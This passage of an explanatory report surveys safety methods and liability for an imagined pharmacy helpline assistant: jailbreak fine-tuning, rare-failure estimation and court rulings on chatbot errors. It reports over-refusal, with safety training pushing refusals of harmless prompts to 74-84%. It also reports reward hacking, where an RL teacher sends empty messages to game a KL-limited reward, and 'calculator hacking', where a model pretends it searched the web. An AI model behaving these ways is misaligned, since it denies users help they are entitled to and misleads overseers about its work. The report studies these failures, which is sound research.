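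Ziegler suggested several reasons. Redwood had asked contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, which encouraged them to write ambiguous injuries, so the training data had few blatant ones. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the last set of examples. The classifier may have learned to recognise the contractors' tricks rather than injuries in general.

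The classifier was also a small model that couldn't learn much from the examples it had. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it rated over 99% of held-out examples from the last round as harmless, although most contained injuries. More examples may not fix this, because the problem is the model's limited ability as well as a gap in the data. Ziegler therefore proposed studying failures that only a capable model could produce, because such a model should also be able to learn to avoid them.

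### Hard prompts from a model's own failures

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) used a model's own failures to choose its training data. They took 5,000 jailbreak prompts from a public collection and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer each one 64 times. Three other models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The Llama model gave only harmless answers to 2,607 of the prompts, only harmful answers to 5, and a mix to the other 2,388.

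They ranked these 2,388 prompts by how often the model had failed, and fine-tuned it on the hardest half, with one of its own safe answers to each prompt as the demonstration. For comparison, they trained other copies on a random half, and on each half mixed with an equal number of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks | Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts |
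|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, with harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, with harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on the hard jailbreak prompts alone made harmful answers much rarer, but the model then refused most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless prompts instead raised that refusal rate only to 32.4%, so most of the increase came from the jailbreak data rather than from fine-tuning itself. Mixing harmless prompts into the jailbreak data reversed part of the increase. In these mixtures, the hardest jailbreak prompts gave better protection than random ones but caused more false refusals of prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

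This method searches only prompts that somebody has already collected. It is also unlikely to find very rare failures. If the model fails on a prompt once in 1,000 answers, the chance of seeing a failure in 64 answers is about 6%, so many of the 2,607 prompts that looked safe may have rare failures. The ranking also ignores severity, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so on a helpline a frequent minor error would rank above an occasional fatal one.

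### A limit for every example

Even after a search has found a rare input, training can neglect it, because a single demonstration hardly affects the average loss. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, add a requirement that every example must meet separately:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_0(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(x_i) \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } i$$

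Here *θ* is the model's parameters, *ℓ*₀ measures what should be good on average, *ℓ* measures the requirement, and *ε* is the limit. In the safety experiment, the *ℓ*₀ term keeps the model close to a helpful but unsafe model on harmless prompts. The limits require a high probability of refusal on every harmful prompt and a low probability on every harmless one.

To enforce the limits, the training program gives each example its own multiplier, *λ*_i, which can't be negative. In the simplest form of the method, it minimises

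$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\ell_0(x_i) + \lambda_i\,(\ell(x_i) - \varepsilon)\big]$$

After a few ordinary updates to the model, the program raises the multiplier of each example that exceeds its limit, in proportion to the excess, and lowers the multipliers of the others. Suppose the limit is 1 nat, the model's penalty on the chewed-patch reply is 21 nats, and each round adds a tenth of the excess. The multiplier rises by 2 each round and reaches 20 after ten rounds without improvement. A routine question with a penalty of 0.5 nats keeps a multiplier of zero. Training therefore concentrates more and more on the replies that the model fits worst. Because this simple version can fail for neural networks, Hounie and colleagues add a term that penalises the square of the excess.

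A limit on the average, by contrast, has only one multiplier for all the examples. The team compared the two approaches on the worst 5% of test examples in three tasks. In the safety task, the average violation among these examples was 0.09 with separate limits and 0.31 with an average limit. In a task that ranked search results, it was 2.4 with separate limits and 120 with an average limit, and tightening the average limit there barely affected the largest violations.

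Separate limits also preserve more helpfulness. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way refused every harmful prompt in one held-out set and lost 5% on a test of helpfulness, while the other methods lost 9% at the same refusal rate. Some limits cannot be met, for example because a demonstration is mislabeled, and the multiplier on such an example would keep growing. A variant of the method therefore loosens individual limits, with a penalty that the developer chooses.

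The test examples came from much the same sources as the training data, and the paper doesn't prove how well the limits carry over from a finite sample to new inputs. A question that isn't in the collection has no multiplier, so if no demonstration mentions a chewed patch, the method can improve replies about one only through similar questions. The method would be more useful after a search had found the question, because it would keep 6,000 routine questions from outweighing that one.

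### Asking when plausible models disagree

The assistant could still hand a customer's question to a pharmacist even if nobody had anticipated it. DAgger consults the expert about situations the learner reaches during training. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that keeps consulting the expert while it works, but less and less often.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a probability for each. Every time it sees the demonstrator act, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted the action well gain probability. It then draws up a shortlist. A model qualifies if its probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. For each action *a*, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any shortlisted model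 *m* gives it, and asks the demonstrator with whatever probability is left over:

$$p(a) = \min_{m} \, m(a), \qquad p(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a p(a)$$

Suppose the shortlist contains two models of the pharmacist. For the chewed patch, one assigns a 95% probability to calling an ambulance and 5% to waiting, and the other assigns 10% and 90%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it advises calling an ambulance with 10% probability and waiting with 5%, and it asks a pharmacist with the remaining 85%. If both models make the same prediction about the missed blood pressure tablet, the imitator answers without asking.

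As long as the true model of the demonstrator is on the shortlist, the imitator never gives an action of its own a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays on the shortlist forever with a probability of at least 1 − *α*/*w*, where *w* is the model's initial probability. They also prove that the imitator asks less and less often, and that events that would be extremely unlikely if the demonstrator were acting remain unlikely with the imitator. Unlike earlier guarantees, including DAgger's, these don't assume that the learner can restart the task after a mistake, which matters if the mistake can kill someone.

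In one toy example, a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, roughly three eighths of which involved a client request. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

The proven guarantee is much weaker than this. It limits the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, and in the toy example, if all the models start with equal probability, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The theorem shows that asking eventually becomes rare, but the limit is too large to help an employer plan a pharmacist's shifts. The proofs also assume that the original list of models includes one that is exactly right, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept will often be unrealistic for human demonstrators.

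### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

Developers already use a less demanding safeguard when they train a language model by RL. They commonly penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, a model that imitates human text. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the new model's output gives, on average, that it came from the new model and not the old one. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitator gives much weaker protection than staying close to the person it imitates.

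Their proof concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and favours those with short programs. For each model, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever earns the most reward. Past data cannot distinguish the two. The second model's program is longer only by the description of the event and the reward. If that takes 30 extra bits, the imitator gives the second model about a billionth of the probability it gives the first.

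Even at a billionth, an RL model could switch to reward-seeking for a one-off penalty of only about 30 bits. More training data barely helps, because it rules out only events that have already happened. Simple new events keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found with road conditions.

An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested part of this argument. One copy played a teacher, a second copy played a student, and the teacher earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The total KL divergence from the original model in each conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. The teacher learned to send empty messages, which led the student to reply with silence, and the scoring software rated silence as neutral. Most of the divergence came at the start of the conversation, because once a transcript contains several empty messages,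 the original model is also likely to produce more of them.

Ten nats correspond to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even that small a share of real conversations. The trained model was therefore probably much further from real teachers than from the imitator. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's transcripts over the 20-nat version's in 89% of comparisons. The experiment produced bad teaching rather than a catastrophe, and the theory describes a kind of imitator that nobody can build, but the result shows that RL can exploit a small error in an imitator.

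One proposal is to replace the ordinary imitator with the one that asks for help. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is on its shortlist of plausible models, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so a model that stays close to the imitator must stay at least as close to the demonstrator. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, even approximately, for a large language model. It would have to keep track of every plausible model of the demonstrator, which in the most general version means every computer program.

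A developer could replace the full list with a handful of neural networks and have the system ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities. Several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model probably wouldn't cover them, since the jailbreak study by Chang, Kuo and colleagues found that such copies fail on nearly the same prompts. If every copy would tell the parent to wait, there is no disagreement, so the system doesn't refer the question to a pharmacist.

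### Reasoning from written rules

One written rule can cover many situations that no demonstration includes. If the helpline has a rule that a child who may have taken someone else's medicine needs emergency care, the assistant could apply it to a child who has chewed a medicine patch, even if no demonstration included such a case. *Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, December 2024) introduced a way to train models to apply written rules, which OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models. The models learn the text of OpenAI's safety rules and practise reasoning about them before they answer.

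*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the basic procedure of deliberative alignment. A developer gives a capable reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant rules, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer then trains a model with SFT to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone. OpenAI uses the same model in both roles, while many later projects use a strong model to write demonstrations for a weaker one.

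*STAR-1* (2025) describes an open version with only about 1,000 demonstrations. Its developers combined the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic into rules for eight categories of harm, and assigned each request to one or more categories to decide which rules applied.

*RAPO* (2026) suggests why such reasoning can help. It treats the reasoning as a series of pairs, each with a concept and a judgement, such as "making a bomb" and "harmful". Once written, these pairs influence the answer in the same way as examples in a prompt. On this account, the reasoning would help little if it never mentioned the dangerous part of a request. For example, an assistant that reasons about skin irritation from a patch, but not about swallowed opioids, may never reach the rule on emergency care.

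In a comment on Ziegler's post about the story filter, Quintin Pope reported a small example of the benefit. GPT-3 missed the injury in the sentence about the exploding eyes when he asked about it directly, but found it when he told it to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that the sentence was an attack on a different model, and that what matters is how easily someone could find a new failure in the model being tested.

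The rules have gaps. For example, a rule about other people's medicines doesn't cover a swallowed battery. The model also learns to apply the rules from a finite set of demonstrations, and earlier behaviour can persist after the training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* attributes remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model and uses that attribution to make answers safer as the model writes them. More reasoning doesn't always improve judgement either. After Ren and colleagues trained models on long mathematical solutions, the models' reasoning often led them to help with harmful requests.

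### The price of added coverage

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety for Whom?* that widening safety coverage can take a lot of work. They wanted an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. To make demonstrations, they told the model to refuse each harmful request and kept the response if a checking program accepted it as a refusal. With one attempt per request, they got no usable refusal for 8,009 requests, or 20% of the collection. Developers normally drop such requests, although they may be the hardest cases. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the number to 79.

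Training on the completed data had these effects:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of political manipulation | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe responses on three general harm benchmarks | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful | 2% | 74% |

The last row comes from 250 safe prompts, of which the model refused 5 before training and 185 after it. The fall in unsafe responses therefore can't show how far the model generalised from training only on political requests to recognising harm, because a model that refused everything would give even fewer unsafe responses.

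Refusal isn't always safe, either. The parent's question mentions a toddler and an opioid, so an assistant trained in this way might well refuse it. The parent then wouldn't be told to call an ambulance, and a benchmark that treats refusals as safe would count this response as a success.

Changing the training data can recover much of the lost helpfulness. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues supplemented the political refusals with about 5,000 requests paired with helpful answers. The model refused 15.2% of the 250 safe prompts when the answers came from an outside source, and 5.2% when it had written the answers itself and a program had checked them, with a modest rise in unsafe responses in the second case.

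They also wrote pairs of requests on the same political topic, one harmful and one harmless, and trained on answers to the harmless ones. On 1,539 new pairs, the model refused 64 harmless requests, down from 507, but failed to refuse 189 harmful ones, up from 125. With 443 fewer false refusals and 64 more failures to refuse, the change is worthwhile only if one such failure does less harm than about seven false refusals, assuming both kinds of request are equally common. If harmless requests are 99 times as common, the figure rises to about 685.

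All of these experiments concern political persuasion, and most use a single model. The 74% rate is also avoidable. The team built on an earlier method, ThinkSafe, whose developers trained the same Qwen model on many kinds of harmful requests. They reported an average of 5.6% unsafe responses on the same three benchmarks, and their model refused only 1.2% of the safe prompts. The two projects may have used different subsets of the prompts, but the comparison suggests that most of the reduction in unsafe responses is possible with few false refusals, and that removing the last few percentage points may require many more.

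## Estimating rare failures before release

Whichever training methods the pharmacy chain uses, it needs to know how often its assistant will fail before it can decide whether the assistant is safe enough to release. The simplest approach is to send the assistant a random sample of real questions and have pharmacists check the replies. If the assistant passes every test, how low must its failure rate be?

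### What a clean test rules out

If the assistant fails on a random question with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about *e*^(−*pn*). This drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* tests without a failure, the chain can therefore be 95% confident that

$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the chain needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. At two minutes per reply, checking them would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. One failure among the 300,000 would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6 in 100,000. If the pharmacists overlook half of the bad replies, the limit doubles.

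If other chains adopt the assistant and it handles 50 million conversations a year, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means about 500 failures a year. There would be that many if the assistant failed every parent whose toddler had chewed an opioid patch and answered everyone else perfectly. To show that it would fail less than once a year, the chain would need 150 million tests without a failure, equal to three years of conversations.

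Checking for a known danger takes much less testing. If the assistant answers 3,000 varied questions about chewed patches without a failure, its failure rate on such questions is probably below 1 in 1,000. Only one conversation in 100,000 concerns a chewed patch, so these questions would then cause at most one failure every two years. This estimate holds only if the test questions resemble what parents would write, and it doesn't cover kinds of question that nobody has collected.

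### Forecasting the riskiest question

Marking one reply per question as a pass or a fail can miss rare failures, because a model that usually answers a question well may still answer it badly once in 1,000 tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most probable next token. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

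In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such small probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. They begin by estimating each test query's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They can sample many replies or, if the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, compute the sentence's probability directly. They then turn each probability into a score:

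$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of queries that score above *ψ*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for the highest scores the logarithm of this share often falls along a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Among *n* queries after release, the highest score should be close to the one that only one query in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives the forecast:

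$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Suppose the ten riskiest of the pharmacy chain's 1,000 test questions give *a* = −4.6 and *b* = −16.1. Converting the forecast scores back into probabilities gives the following:

| Number of questions | Highest score | Chance of a bad reply to the riskiest question |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 million | −0.5 | 19% |
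| 50 million | 0.35 | about 50% |

Testing one reply to each of the 1,000 questions would almost certainly find no failures. But according to the forecast, the questions asked in a year of use would include one that the assistant answers badly about half the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time.

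The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. Because 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000.

In most of these tests, the behaviour was writing one specific sentence, although many other replies would have been just as harmful. In a smaller experiment, the team counted any reply that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would produce such a reply more than half the time.

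The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in what users ask or attackers who adapt to the model. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the test, but the last row of the table extrapolates by a factor of 50,000.

### Kinds of question that the test lacks

Even when the distribution of questions stays the same, a test of 1,000 helpline questions will probably include none about a chewed patch. If the riskiest questions in the test are all about ibuprofen, a line fitted to them may be useless for predicting what the assistant will tell a parent who asks about a chewed patch.

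Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can then be far too low. They also point out that a better forecasting formula may not help. If a model's behaviour on common inputs is only weakly related to its behaviour on rare ones, no method that uses only the common inputs can predict how the model will behave on the rare ones.

They tried the forecast on real WildChat prompts marked toxic, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, a much worse result than the 34% in the original study. One likely reason is that Jones and colleagues had a model write all the queries about a substance from the same instruction, so their queries were probably less varied than real ones.

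Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. Forecasts also improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, though these contained the same kinds of prompt as the training sets. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by misbehaving later in its reply.

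### Sampling from a worse model

Measuring a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of replies to a single question. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling, in which they sample from an altered model that fails more often and then correct for the alteration. They make the unsafe version by shifting the original model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write some harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. For *k* sampled answers, the estimate is

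$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *p*(*x*_i) and *q*(*x*_i) are the probabilities of answer *x*_i under the original and unsafe models, and *h*(*x*_i) is 1 if a judge model labels the answer harmful and 0 if not. This method used 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling and matched its results.

This saving let the team measure how much wording matters. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings weren't meant to get around safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but for the riskiest rewording the chance was 19%. The pharmacy chain therefore can't rely on testing one wording of the chewed-patch question, however many replies it samples.

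In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extended importance sampling to much rarer events by training the altered model instead of only shifting its activations. They tested models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, mostly on simple events such as a particular token appearing in a short text. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included.

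In importance sampling, the altered model may produce only some of the original's types of failure. An altered helpline assistant might often tell parents to wait an hour but hardly ever tell them to put the child to bed, even if the original does both. The estimate would then usually be too low. Yang and colleagues note that their check on the estimate's stability can look good even when the samples don't include a whole type of failure.

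### Low probability estimation

These sampling methods start from a particular question. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead ask how often random inputs lead a model to a particular output. They call this problem low probability estimation when the probability is too small to find by plain sampling.

The researchers used language models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any current assistant. The inputs were strings of random tokens from sources such as English text or Python code, and the event was the model ranking a chosen token as the most likely to come next. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

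One family of methods searches for inputs that make the model output the chosen token, then uses importance sampling to correct for the bias the search introduces. For example, a program can search by repeatedly replacing one token of the input, favouring replacements that make the chosen output more likely.

The other family extrapolates from the model's activations on ordinary inputs, without having to find one that produces the output. The better of its two methods splits the activations for each input into two parts, then pairs each first part with the second parts from all the other inputs. This turns thousands of real samples into millions or billions of artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the chosen token. The method treats the two parts as independent, though Wu and Hilton ensured only that they were uncorrelated, a weaker condition.

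The search methods did better at all three model sizes, and both families beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a case for using activations, because some inputs are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code that nobody can feasibly trace back to its input. Searching for an input that produces a particular code would fail, but the chance of that code is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. Training a model to lower an activation-based estimate might also be a new way to reduce failures, whereas training it to lower a search-based estimate amounts to adversarial training.

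Many of the estimates in Wu and Hilton's comparison were zero, which their scoring formula can't handle. So they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real developer wouldn't have. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduced a scoring rule that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

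They also developed a method that uses activations and divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, eight steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give an overall probability of 1 in 100 million. At each step, the program keeps the activations closest to producing the chosen token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and measures what share of the copies get even closer.

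On Wu and Hilton's models, the best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was weighted. When underestimates and overestimates were weighted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the older activation method on the two-layer model. The older activation method tends to overestimate, so it beat the new one when underestimates were weighted much more heavily. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and Wu and Hilton's adjustment had hidden these zeros.

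The pharmacy chain should prefer a method that tends to overestimate the failure rate, because a false alarm takes up some of a pharmacist's time, while an estimate that is too low could lead to a child's death. But nobody has shown that these methods work on a model the size of the chain's assistant, or for an event as complicated as dangerous medical advice. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as "not a formal safety-certification method".

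### Checking forecasts against real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' failure rates with the rates it measured after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write its own. Another model then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies showing each kind was the forecast. After release, the team graded real conversations in the same way to check the forecasts.

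The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, though, they were no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's. They were more useful when a rate changed by at least half, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live system.

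Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests.

Outside researchers can make these forecasts from public conversations, with some loss of accuracy. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. In a related blog post, OpenAI reports that 95% of its forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11.

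None of this reliably detects very rare failures. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

### What a developer could claim

All these methods count only failures that somebody has defined and the judge recognises. If the pharmacists check whether replies are accurate but not whether they are urgent enough, a calm and accurate paragraph about opioids passes every test. Developers can also search for failures they haven't defined. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. However, this is only one success, and calculator hacking was a fairly common behaviour.

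The chain could responsibly publish a statement like this: "Pharmacists checked the assistant's replies to 300,000 randomly chosen questions from last spring and found none that would delay emergency care. If customers keep asking similar questions and our pharmacists rarely miss a bad reply, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100,000. At 50 million conversations a year, that could still mean up to 500 failures." The chain should also publish the results of its targeted tests, how often its pharmacists miss planted bad replies, and how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

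The more speculative methods can support a decision to delay a release but not a claim of safety. If the chain extrapolates from its riskiest test questions and forecasts a 50% chance of a bad reply to some question next year, it has good reason to examine those questions before release. A forecast of a one-in-a-billion chance would be weak evidence of safety, because the test may not have included the kind of question that leads to bad replies.

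A published failure rate goes out of date when customers' questions or the assistant's tools change substantially, so the chain has to draw a new sample.

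## Legal liability for a rare harmful answer

Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant tells the parent to wait and see, and the toddler who chewed the opioid patch suffers brain damage. The chain can show that such answers are rarer than 1 in 100,000. That can help in court if the parent's claim depends on whether the chain took reasonable care, but it helps much less if the claim depends only on whether a statement was false or a product unsafe.

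No court in the best-known chatbot cases has traced the harm to a gap in demonstrations. Court records seldom show which stage of training produced an answer, because a claimant can usually win without knowing this. In several complaints, the claimants instead blame deliberate design choices, such as making a chatbot agreeable. The cases therefore show how judges treat a harmful answer regardless of its cause in training.

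### Misrepresentation: a refund that did not exist

The most cited ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, applied within the 90 days, and got no refund.

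Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, and it must have made the statement negligently. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or a fixed page. He found that the link to the correct policy didn't excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded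 C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced ones. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Nobody in the Air Canada case asked how often the chatbot was wrong. A low error rate could in principle have helped the airline, because the question was whether it had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. But the airline gave no evidence that it had tested the chatbot and didn't say what kind of chatbot it was, so we can't tell whether it was a language model, let alone whether its training demonstrations had a gap.

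The decision is also weak authority. It doesn't bind other courts, Moffatt had no lawyer, and the airline, represented by an employee, never produced the contract terms it relied on. Still, the reasoning about responsibility is simple enough that the pharmacy chain should expect other judges to agree. A wrong answer about Sunday opening hours would cost the chain very little under this theory, because damages only cover the customer's loss.

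### A company's own words: the Munich ruling

Google received a stricter ruling in Germany, where the claimants didn't have to show carelessness. The case concerned AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. In January 2026, somebody searched for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described dishonest business practices, subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. One of its linked sources, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publisher.

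On 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and one of its subsidiaries. The ruling is an interim injunction, not an award of damages. The claimants had to show that the statements were Google's own, that they unlawfully harmed the claimants' business reputation, and that Google might repeat them. Under the German rule the court applied, the injunction did not depend on whether Google was at fault.

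Search engines normally have to act on other people's content only after someone reports a clear violation. The court held that this protection didn't apply, because the overview evaluated the search results in its own words and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced it. The court added that victims would otherwise have little protection, since they can't sue the linked websites for claims those websites never made.

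Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a company remains liable for a false statement even if readers could discover the truth. It added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

Rarity didn't help Google, and variation in the overviews may have hurt its case. By the hearing, the same search produced different text, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the other company. But Google hadn't given a binding promise to stop, and the court found that its algorithms might produce the old claims again. Any company whose model samples its answers has this problem. If the pharmacy chain's assistant falsely accuses a local doctor of overprescribing in one reply out of 1,000, the chain can't rule out a repetition by showing that the next 20 replies are fine.

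Each breach of the injunction can cost Google up to €250,000. German law allows such a fine only if Google is at fault, so Google could presumably defend itself by showing that it had taken serious steps to prevent a repetition. The court did not need to decide whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only once someone complains, because the publisher had complained twice and a similar text was still appearing eight days after the first complaint.

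*When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged*, by the law firm SKW Schwarz (2026), compares the Munich ruling with one from Berlin four days later that reached a different result. A perfume company had objected to Google's overviews recommending cheaper imitations of its scents. The Berlin court held that Google wasn't using the company's trademarks as its own, because the text stayed close to the search results and linked every statement to one. The two courts applied different areas of law, but their rulings suggest that a company takes on more responsibility as its model's answer moves further from its sources. An assistant that writes its own medical advice is closer to the Munich case.

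Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No public report of a filing or a decision has appeared since.

### Negligence: what a reasonable company would have done

In the United States, the injured toddler's family would probably sue for negligence. They would have to show that the chain owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

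$$B < P L$$

Suppose ten parents a year ask about a chewed patch, the assistant tells one in ten of them to wait, and one in ten of those children dies. That is an expected 0.1 deaths a year, or a loss of $1 million a year if a court values each death at $10 million. Checking replies to 3,000 varied questions about chewed patches takes about 100 hours, which costs $8,000 at $80 an hour, and would almost certainly expose a 10% failure rate. The chain was negligent under Hand's formula if it didn't run this test.

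The calculation has to include the risk to all the chain's customers, because the test protects every one of them. A failure can therefore be worth preventing even if, as the chain might object, the chance of a death in any one conversation is only 1 in 10 million.

Rarity helps the chain more if nobody had thought of chewed patches. The chain could then have found the problem only through a broad search, such as checking replies to 300,000 random questions for $800,000. That sample would include roughly three questions about chewed patches and have only a 26% chance of catching a bad reply to any of them. The search would prevent about $260,000 of expected loss a year from this hazard, much less than it costs. It might still be worthwhile for the other hazards it would reveal, but the family would have to prove that.

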